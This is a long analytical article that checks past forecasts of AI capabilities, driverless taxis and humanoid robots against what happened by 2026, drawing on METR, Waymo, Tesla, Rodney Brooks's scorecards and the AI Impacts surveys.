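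The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario was more accurate on revenue than the median respondent to the AI Digest survey, but less accurate on the benchmark that both covered. The AI Futures Project marked most of its descriptive predictions as on pace, including that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to catch on while coding agents began to change programming. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now thinks the lead was two months at most. The group graded its own predictions, but it points out which of its correct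 descriptions were already true when it published them.

If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeover of AI research and rise to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Counting from April 2025, the 21 months to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to its end become about 51. The group itself expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for that it estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030.

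### Predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, finished third in the AI Digest survey. She overestimated nearly every benchmark and said she "completely bombed" the revenue question, for which she predicted $17 billion. In mid-January 2026 she published new predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, so she expected it to grow fivefold. By early March she thought the forecast was clearly too low. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which was already more than half the doublings needed to reach 24 hours.

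Nobody can say precisely how wrong Cotra was. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR gives a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. Cotra had already noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. Unless METR finishes them in time, her question may have no reliable answer on 31 December, even if everyone agrees that the models have passed 24 hours.

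LEAP's panel forecast the 80% horizon, which is shorter and so easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Mythos preview's result exceeded the public's forecast before the survey closed and was within half an hour of the other two.

These medians look like extrapolations of an older, slower trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January, put the average doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. If the 80% horizon had grown at the first rate from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, it would have reached about 3.7 hours by the end of the year, close to the panelists' forecasts. At the second rate, it would have reached about 11 hours. In March, METR lowered its estimates for recent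 models by up to 20%, so the second figure may be too high. Still, the panelists seem to have given little weight to the recent acceleration, and the Mythos result suggests that they should have given it more.

Cotra's other numerical forecasts were closer. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, and Epoch AI's September page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, her median was $110 billion, with an 80% chance of less than $300 billion. Anthropic's was reportedly above $65 billion in July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters, 2026) and OpenAI's near $70 billion in September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, Axios, 2026), though both reports rely on unnamed sources. If the reports are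 right, the combined total is already above her median but well below $300 billion.

She also chose ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five that she gave about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she assessed them as of 13 August:

| Task | Chance given in January | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play a video game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
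| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory venue | 20% | Ambiguous |
| Match a top player at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not done |
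| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
| Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports this only weakly. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at an even rate. The actual number was between two and five, depending on how the uncertain cases are counted. AI was clearly ahead of her expectations in mathematics, but roughly on schedule in video and logistics. She also delegated much of the checking to two AI models, which gave conflicting answers about the birthday party. She warns that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

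The outcome of the mathematics prediction depends on what counts as writing a paper. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that other software could check, so Cotra felt that her prediction had failed "in spirit". But she had said "write a paper", and several people told her that AI could find the proofs without being able to explain them well enough for a journal. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI has since published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The remaining question is whether a top journal would accept any of them.

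### Claims made in public

So far, most of the wrong forecasts of what AI systems could do have underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasts that company heads give in interviews have tended to overestimate it. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months.

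In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of such statements, Taylor marked Musk's claim mostly false and Amodei's "false in the relevant sense", since she doesn't consider the number of lines a meaningful measure. Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant, and the most charitable reading is that he meant his own company's. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is eight months after the end of Amodei's window and possibly still short of 90%, at a company that uses AI more than almost any other. The share was in the low single digits in early 2025, so Amodei was right to expect a large increase, though it came later than he predicted.

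Jessica Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI. One of these was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, but the best result she found was 37.2%. Another was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. One prediction was partly correct. The only fully correct one came from Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field, who said that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he and Miles Brundage had agreed on. In the remaining prediction, from 2023, Taylor herself doubted that AI would handle a certain kind of word puzzle by 2025, but it did.

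Some of the claims for 2026 that she collected can now be checked. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, said that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He was comfortably right by METR's 50% time horizon, but at an 80% success rate the best published figure was about three hours. Peter Wildeford, who came 14th in the AI Digest survey, thought it very likely that data centres drawing more than one gigawatt would be fully operational by then. In September, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the largest at about 946 megawatts. Despite his good record on software benchmarks, he had expected construction to go slightly faster than it did.

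### Why both findings can hold

Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. A tournament organiser reports the median of a whole group, which gives the boldest forecasters little influence, while a journalist looking for a quotation favours them. If AI Digest had published only the ten highest answers to each question in its survey, the respondents would have seemed to overestimate nearly everything.

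Grading claims as they come due also biases reviews toward finding that forecasts were too fast. Suppose 100 commentators each name the year by which AI will do most office work. Their median is 2035, and it happens in 2032, so the group was three years too slow. But a reviewer at the end of 2026 can grade only the few who said 2025 or 2026, all of whom were too fast. A claim of the form "by 2030" also can't be graded as an underestimate. If someone had predicted in 2022 that AI would reach gold-medal level at the olympiad by 2030, a reviewer would have marked the prediction correct in 2025, not too slow. A numerical forecast, such as one of the score on MATH, can be graded as too high or too low.

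Forecast errors also varied with the subject of the question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions of four kinds. Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance. Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction. Prieto acknowledges that some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress. The ones on computing power, for example, included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

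A benchmark is a small, clearly specified target that AI companies can train their models towards, and they have a strong incentive to do so because they announce the scores when they release a model. Replacing half of all office workers also requires reliability and employers willing to change how their offices work. Most public claims that failed in 2025 were about broad abilities or effects of this kind, while the tournaments that underestimated progress relied heavily on benchmarks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict.

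Revenue is an exception to the rule that practical effects lag behind test scores. It measures what customers will pay for, which is closer to usefulness than any benchmark score. A group of unusually enthusiastic forecasters expected $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Lowering their forecast to allow for a lag would have made it less accurate.

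## How forecasts of driverless cars turned out

Unlike the revenue forecasts, most forecasts of driverless cars would have been more accurate if they had allowed for a lag. A driverless car is a robot with a fairly narrow job. Company heads have been predicting dates for driverless cars since at least 2012, so there is a longer record to check than for humanoid or household robots.

Many of these predictions depend on a scale of automation levels. A level 4 car never needs a human to take over, but it may work only in certain areas or weather. A level 5 car has no such limits, and Brooks notes that no company claims to have reached that level. He says that "self-driving" implicitly meant level 4 when he made his predictions in 2018.

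### Twenty predictions by executives

Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that industry executives had made by March 2017 about when driverless cars would arrive. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true by the start of 2026. The chart gives the year of each prediction and marks the ones that Brooks saw companies later walk back (Brooks 2023, *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*).

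The 18 predictions all depended on the same technology becoming reliable, so they were not independent. With the modest correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier for the State of AI Report, they carry about as much information as four independent predictions, and the Wilson interval for the true success rate of such predictions runs from 0 to almost 50%. If all 18 were independent, the upper limit would be 18%.

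Brooks, who is a sceptic, also chose what went on the list. Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to be a decade or more away, so more careful executives seem to have been common. The list is good evidence that confident early dates were wrong, but weak evidence of what the industry as a whole believed.

Short summaries of such predictions also tend to omit the speaker's hedges. The website Driverless Future, which collected these forecasts, headed one "Ford CEO expects fully autonomous cars by 2020". But Ford's Mark Fields said in January 2015 that "somebody" would probably introduce autonomous vehicles within five years, and that it wouldn't be Ford, according to Transport Topics' *Ford CEO Predicts Driverless Cars on Roads in Five Years*.

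Brooks's chart lists Jaguar Land Rover as promising fully autonomous cars by 2024. In CAR magazine's *Wolfgang Epple on Jag's tech future*, the company's research director said it would be "a minimum of five years" before such a car went on sale. The magazine summarized this as "Fully autonomous driving in five years", but the director had given only an earliest date, and that prediction has held up. The chart entry may rest on a different statement.

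IEEE Spectrum's *Nissan Says: Leave the Driving to Us* reported that Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, had committed to introducing a technology called Autonomous Drive by 2020. But according to Futurism's *CEO: Nissan will be ready with autonomous driving by 2020*, he expected it to assist the driver, and a totally driverless car was not the company's goal. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said it would be five years at most before "ordinary people can experience this". eTeknix greatly exaggerated his claim in its headline, *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. Even Brin's actual forecast did badly. In May 2019 only 400 approved people could ride in Waymo's trial in Phoenix, with a safety driver on board.

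Other promises were as firm as their summaries suggest. Fields later announced that Ford would mass-produce fully autonomous vehicles, and MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reported that both Ford and BMW had set a date of 2021, which neither met. In The Star's *NuTonomy hopes for Q2 2018 launch of paid Singapore self-driving car rides* (2017), the start-up's chief executive only "hopes" to launch a service the following spring, but even that was too early.

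In December 2016, the director of a robotics institute at the University of California San Diego said that driverless cars were 10 to 15 years away, while carmakers were saying five. His forecast, which puts their arrival between 2026 and 2031, looks reasonable so far. He also predicted that children born that year would never get to drive a car, but the World Economic Forum's *The car industry is heading towards a driverless future* (2017) pointed out that the average American vehicle was more than 11 years old, so ordinary cars would stay on the road long after driverless ones went on sale.

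### Driverless taxis in 2026

Driverless cars did arrive as a taxi service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest one in the United States. At the end of 2025 it operated in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it had promised to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026. By September 2026 it was in all of them, and in Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities, though another count from the same week gives 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo had also kept its promise to add two cities in 2025. Its short-term announcements have been far more reliable than the 2017 promises, probably because it was repeating something it had already done elsewhere.

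Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet figures, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The estimates add up to at least 3,600, about twice the 1,836 in a similar estimate from August 2025. Waymo is still enlarging its service areas, and added nearly 250 square miles across five cities in a single week in October (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

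Data from California's regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. In all of 2024, Waymo provided 4 million rides across all its cities. This counts as deployment, at least in parts of California. It is less clear whether the service makes money. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive.

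The cars still get help from people. Brooks describes three groups: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff, and gig workers who get around $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. The remote staff look at a car's situation and give it instructions such as "turn left instead", but the car does the driving.

This system failed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm this. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked intersections, and the company paused the service. In May 2026 it pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to hours of traffic jams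 in northern San Francisco.

Amazon's Zoox, the second American service, runs vehicles without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free, but passengers had to apply. By midyear it had expanded in San Francisco, though Brooks still considered it "not really available to the public".

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was once ahead of both. It had planned to launch a driverless service in San Francisco in 2019, but its chief executive, Dan Ammann, postponed it because the cars needed more testing, as Emerj reported. After the service launched, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road in 2023, and the company suspended operations. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) then suggested that sceptics would feel "ultimately validated". They were right about Cruise, whose programme GM closed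 in December 2024 after nearly a decade and $10 billion, but Waymo's expansion soon made that verdict look premature for the industry as a whole.

In China, Baidu said in late 2025 that it was providing about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week. This was fewer than Waymo later provided in California alone, but it showed that the technology does not depend on one company or one country's roads.

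Tesla has the longest series of missed dates. The first four rows below come from Brooks (2019), and the fifth from Brooks (2025).

| Date of claim | What Elon Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | They didn't |
| 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | None had by May 2019 |
| 2017 | People could safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | They couldn't |
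| April 2019 | A million cars able to drive without anyone paying attention in 2020 | No driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025 | A taxi service in Austin with an employee in the front seat |
| During 2025 | 500 taxis in Austin and service in six more cities by the end of the year | By November, a plan to double the original 30 taxis, and no new cities |

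Reports in mid-December 2025 described Teslas driving around Austin with nobody on board, but the cars that carried customers still had safety monitors. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi had a person inside it or following in another car. Brooks is openly hostile to Tesla's claims, but counts of cars and cities leave little room for bias. A forecaster who predicted each year that Musk would miss his next date for a driverless service would have done very well.

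### What Brooks predicted

On 1 January 2018 Brooks made five predictions about driverless taxis, all in the "no earlier than" form:

- A service in a major US city with fixed pick-up and drop-off points and limits on weather and time of day would come no earlier than 2021.
- Services covering larger areas in ten major cities would come no earlier than 2025.
- Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities would come no earlier than 2028.
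- A service in a major city that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032.
- Services on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York, would come no earlier than 2035.

The ten-city prediction was right, since Waymo had only five cities at the end of 2025. In the middle of 2026, Brooks also declared the 50-city prediction correct, 18 months early. He reasoned that Waymo would double its cities in 2026 and would then have to multiply them by five in 2027. But by September 2026, Waymo had added nine cities, nearly tripling its total. It will have about 32 by the end of 2027 if it keeps adding cities at that pace, or about 110 if it keeps multiplying them at the same rate. The slower growth is much more likely, because each city needs cars and staff, and Brooks says Waymo hasn't announced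 any plan to reach 50. His prediction will probably turn out to be right, but he should have waited until the end of 2027 to declare it correct.

The wording could also make the prediction hard to judge if the number gets close to 50. Waymo's San Francisco service runs to San Jose, so one market covers two of the 100 biggest cities. The prediction also refers to "such" services "as above", and the prediction above it specifies cars that people drive at other times. If a judge insisted on that condition, no Waymo service would count.

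### The Waymo ruling

The prediction about arbitrary pick-up points is the one people argue about. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He didn't mark the prediction as wrong, though, on the grounds that people help the cars remotely and that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. For example, Waymo sometimes drops him half a block from his house in the rain.

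A judge could therefore apply any of three criteria. The first allows no human help, the second allows remote help, and the third allows remote help but requires the car to stop exactly where a human taxi driver would. Here is how Brooks's five predictions stand under each.

| Prediction | No human help | Remote help allowed | Remote help allowed, exact stops required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted service, 2021 | Right | Possibly wrong by three months | Possibly wrong by three months |
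| Ten cities, 2025 | Right | Right | Right |
| Fifty cities, 2028 | Almost certainly right | Probably right | Probably right |
| Arbitrary stops, 2032 | Open | Wrong by eight years | Open |
| All streets in two districts, 2035 | Open | Open | Open |

The first row lists a possible miss because Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The service covered suburbs, so a judge could reasonably decide that it wasn't yet in a major city. If it does count, two of the three predictions settled under the second criterion were too pessimistic. Under the first criterion, Brooks has made no mistakes, but none of his five predictions can be proved wrong until the cars need no help from anyone.

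Critics say that Brooks is ruling in his own favour. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, the user bhelkey accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another user correctly replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so these figures leave out remote advice. Brooks has cited reports of remote input every one to two miles, and later "every few miles", but Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars receive it. In an earlier discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one user had heard from friends that the interval was more than 100 miles. The same user worried that Brooks would find a reason to reject any figure Waymo gave, and another suggested that an outside platform judge the predictions.

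In his mid-2026 post, Brooks defended his prediction by arguing that companies had promised taxis that would drive themselves and have delivered something else. If his prediction was about what they promised, he wants credit for saying that it would take longer. Whether the cars need remote staff also matters commercially, because a taxi company that pays such staff saves less by removing the driver.

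Brooks's argument is serious, but his own earlier statements count against it. The prediction does not mention remote staff, and its wording was the same in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), years before the dispute. His comment beside it notes only that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis can do this today, which describes the service from the passenger's side. In May 2019 he set out three tests for an autonomous taxi, all of which Waymo passes: no human safety driver, members of the public who choose the destination and pay, and regular streets with ordinary traffic. He added that passengers should be able to go anywhere a current taxi can go, which gives some support to his complaint about stopping places but none to the one about remote help.

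He has also been inconsistent. For the 50-city prediction he now accepts services with remote operators, because "the world has changed out from under me". If he applied that rule to the 2032 prediction, the only remaining reason not to count it as wrong would be where the cars stop, and half a block is a small difference for a prediction that was off by eight years. His latest count of open predictions seems to leave out the 2032 prediction, since his table has seven car predictions dated 2031 or later but he counts six. If he holds to the strict reading, the prediction should stay open until 2032.

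It is fairest to say that Brooks was wrong by about eight years, while noting that the cars have remote help. A city official who used his prediction in 2018 to plan for when residents could hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat would have planned for the wrong decade. Brooks deserves credit for publishing the evidence of his error, including the words "8 years earlier than I predicted".

An executive who had predicted this one milestone for 2021 would have been about three years too early, while Brooks's forecast was at least eight years too late. But most of the executives were promising something bigger, such as cars for sale or mass production, and those still haven't arrived. Brooks was much closer than they were on how slowly the service would spread.

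In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's driverless car project, suggested that people might be able to buy a driverless car in about four years, and said his goal was for his 12-year-old son never to need a licence. In 2019 he expected small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50. The small-scale deployments arrived on time, but the forecast of a gradual spread can't be fully checked until at least 2049.

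## How forecasts of humanoid and household robots turned out

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016, in the first of the AI Impacts surveys. The researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022 and computers to write good school essays about four years later, but the essays came first. They didn't expect a two-legged robot to outrun the fastest people until about 2028, but robots were running that fast by April 2026.

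The table lists three of them alongside the predictions Brooks made in January 2018 about household and delivery robots, and an investment forecast made in 2024.

| Prediction | Made by | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Researchers, 2016 | About 2022 | Late: robots fold laundry in a few laundromats, but probably more slowly than people |
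| A robot assembles any LEGO set | Researchers, 2016 | Late 2024 | Unsettled |
| A two-legged robot beats the fastest runners over 5 km | Researchers, 2016 | Early 2028 | Feasible by April 2026 at the latest |
| A laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van into a house | Brooks, 2018 | No earlier than 2025 | Right |
| Such parcel robots are in use | Brooks, 2018 | No earlier than 2028 | Almost certainly right |
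| A laboratory robot can get around almost any US home | Brooks, 2018 | No earlier than 2026 | Probably right, but disputable |
| A robot gives old people several kinds of physical help | Brooks, 2018 | No earlier than 2028 | Probably right |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Brooks, 2018 | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Investment in humanoids trails off | State of AI Report, 2024 | Within a year | Wrong: it roughly doubled |

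### Laundry, LEGO and a five-kilometre race

The dates in the first three rows are when the pooled forecast reached 50%, counted from May and June 2016. Only about 30 people answered each question, so the dates are rough. When Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023, all three tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible by 2033 in the pooled forecast. Wiring a new house was the only robot task that respondents put later, at around 2040. A task counts as feasible if a top laboratory could achieve it within a year, whether or not any laboratory tries.

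The running question is when a two-legged robot could "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". This still looked a long way off in April 2025, when Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoids. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, and would have had to run nearly three times as fast to match the human record. Only six of the 20 teams finished, according to Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon*. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), published on a Chinese state website, acknowledges that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout the race.

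A robot managed that within a year. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid called Flash (some reports call it Lightning), made by the Chinese company Honor, ran the 21 kilometres in 50 minutes 26 seconds without remote control. Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57:20 a month earlier. Another Honor robot finished in 48:19 under remote control, but Flash won because the organisers multiply remote-controlled times by 1.2, which raised the other robot's time to 57:59. About 40% of the robots ran autonomously, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

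At Flash's average speed, five kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, which is faster than Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track world record of 12:35. No robot has actually beaten the fastest runners in a race. The robots in Beijing had their own lanes, and the man who won the human race took 1:07:47, far off the half-marathon record. Flash also crashed into a railing near the end, and somebody had to help it up. But the survey asked about feasibility, and a company whose robot can keep up this speed for 21 kilometres could surely win a five-kilometre race within a year. The 2016 forecast was therefore about two years too pessimistic.

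The survey counted a task as feasible once a well-resourced laboratory could do it within a year, and under that definition the error may be closer to three years. Honor did the task in April 2026, so it was presumably already feasible in April 2025, when the best robot in the first race still needed more than two and a half hours. A feasibility forecast can therefore come true before there is any visible sign of it, and hardly anyone watching that race would have called the task feasible.

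Robots have since become faster than humans over short distances too. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that it also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record. Global Times is a state newspaper, and China has made humanoid robots a national priority, so independent confirmation of these times would be useful.

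A robot's running speed is weak evidence of how well it can do housework. Brooks notes that robots filmed dancing and somersaulting have practised those moves for the exact floors and walls in the film. A half-marathon is harder than those routines, but the robot still runs on a hard surface in a clear lane and never has to pick anything up.

The survey asked when AI would be able to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". By the end of 2025, robots from the start-up Weave Robotics were folding laundry in several San Francisco laundromats, according to Jacobs in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. These robots may be useful even if they are much slower than shop staff, because a laundromat can leave them running overnight. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as humans, and unless some laboratory has done much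 better, they are already more than four years behind the forecast. Companies have been filming robots with laundry for years, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the delay.

The LEGO forecast was that by late 2024 a robot would be able to assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions, using hardware that nobody built specially for the job. According to the question, the best robots in 2016 could join single large pieces. A film of a robot finishing one small set would be progress, but it wouldn't settle the question, because some sets have thousands of pieces. A fair test would be to pick twenty sets at random from the catalogue and have a robot try to assemble them. Until somebody runs such a test, it is better to leave the forecast unresolved than to count it as a failure.

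The researchers weren't too optimistic about every robot task, but they got the order of the tasks badly wrong. In 2016 they expected machines to reach each of these after the following number of years:

| Task | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 5.6 |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 8.2 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 9.6 |
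| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 11.8 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 43.4 |

The AI researchers surveyed thought folding a shirt would be easier for a machine than writing a sorting program, and they expected machines to do research mathematics more than 30 years after a robot could beat humans in a footrace. Roboticists might have ordered the tasks better, but the survey didn't include them. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which roboticists and AI experts gave similar median dates for high-level machine intelligence, 2065 and 2061. The two groups might still have disagreed about specific tasks such as folding laundry.

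### Parcels, steps, old age and hands

In his parcel prediction, Brooks also said that a laboratory demonstration would come no earlier than 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything like such a robot. He had hoped for more progress by then, and he now doubts that such robots will be in use this decade, or even that a laboratory will demonstrate one.

Brooks was too optimistic, but his prediction was still correct, because nobody gave such a demonstration before 2025. He didn't write down the year he thought most likely. If he had given a median of 2025, he would have to mark it as a miss.

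In 2019 a large American carmaker and a humanoid company released a video of a humanoid robot getting out of a van and taking a package to a front stoop. The pavement was wide, one electric scooter was in the way, and the robot had three steps to climb. The video should not count as a laboratory demonstration under Brooks's prediction, which requires the robot to put the package inside the house. If it did count, the prediction would be wrong by six years. Brooks dismisses the video as theatre and says that robots are not much closer to making even this kind of delivery for real.

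In mid-2026 he also declared that the second half of the prediction, that nobody would deploy such robots before 2028, was correct. This early ruling is much safer than the one on driverless taxis in 50 cities. Waymo was already running a service and adding cities, whereas parcel robots would have to go from no convincing demonstration to routine use in 18 months.

Brooks made a similar early ruling on his prediction that robots able to help old people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would arrive no earlier than 2028. In January 2026 he acknowledged that a few laboratories, especially in countries with ageing populations, had demonstrated robots for single tasks. By the middle of the year he was saying that none of these demonstrations was solid, by which he meant one that "works again and again".

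Brooks's mid-2026 ruling is probably right, but it assumes that the robot has to be in use. For parcels, he gave separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and for deployment, but for help with old age he gave one date and didn't say which he meant. If a laboratory built one machine that could reliably do two or three of these tasks before 2028, a critic could fairly say that he was wrong.

His ruling on moving around a home is easier to challenge. In January 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could "navigate around just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He says Amazon's Astro robot and Matic's robot vacuum navigate impressively, but neither can handle a step.

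Four-legged robots are much better at steps. Brooks doesn't count the small ones as home robots because their flailing legs make them unsafe around children and they can't do anything useful besides scramble about. But his 2018 prediction didn't require the robots to be safe or useful. He makes a better argument elsewhere in the same post, that four-legged robots still slip and can't open unfamiliar doors. A robot that can't get past a closed door can't get around most homes, so he was probably right on that ground.

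Brooks is the only judge of his own forecasts, so his experience and interests are relevant, though they don't settle whether he ruled correctly. He has unusual experience of real homes, since a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in them. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes warehouse robots that roll.

Brooks's prediction about robot hands is still open. He expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. In his January 2026 update, he reported that suction grippers had become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles, while hands with fingers had improved very slowly. Suction grippers already handle packaged goods, so a broader prediction about "robots that can pick up varied objects" might already have come true.

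In 2025 he added that the dexterity of deployable robots would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This will be hard to judge because "pathetic" has no threshold, and he says that robot hands may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic. A better test would use his own examples of what people can do, such as picking up things they can't see or holding several small objects in one hand while moving them around. For example, he could have predicted that no robot on sale before 2037 will be able to find a named key in a full handbag by touch, which would be just as sceptical and which anyone could check.

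### Robots shipped and robots at work

On 1 January 2026, Brooks wrote that the robots of today's humanoid companies had not demonstrated any practical work. Agility Robotics is a counterexample, although its robots do a simple job. Jacobs reports that the company has deployed hundreds of its Digit robots to pick up and carry items in warehouses, and that Amazon and the car-parts supplier Schaeffler use them.

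"Hundreds deployed" is still hard to interpret, because a company can deploy a robot in a trial that it pays for itself. The same problem affects every count of humanoid robots. Here is an invented example of a company that ships 1,000:

| What is counted | Robots |
|---|---|
| Shipped | 1,000 |
| At customers' sites, excluding universities and the maker's own buildings | 400 |
| Doing work that a customer pays for | 100 |
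| Equivalent number working autonomously, if a person steers them 30% of the time | 70 |

The company could announce 1,000 shipments while a critic said that it had the equivalent of 70 working robots, and both would be right. Forecasters should therefore specify which row they mean. Production targets are an even weaker measure of paid work. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could be making a million of its Optimus humanoids a year by 2030, and Tesla would meet that target even if none of the robots were put to work.

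BGR's *Will Humanoid Robots Take Over Your Smart Home?* reports that the Chinese company XPENG is aiming its humanoid at jobs as a receptionist, shop guide and tour guide. A robot receptionist would count as a deployed humanoid, but it would be poor evidence about whether robots can do household chores, because it could work all day without using its hands for anything difficult.

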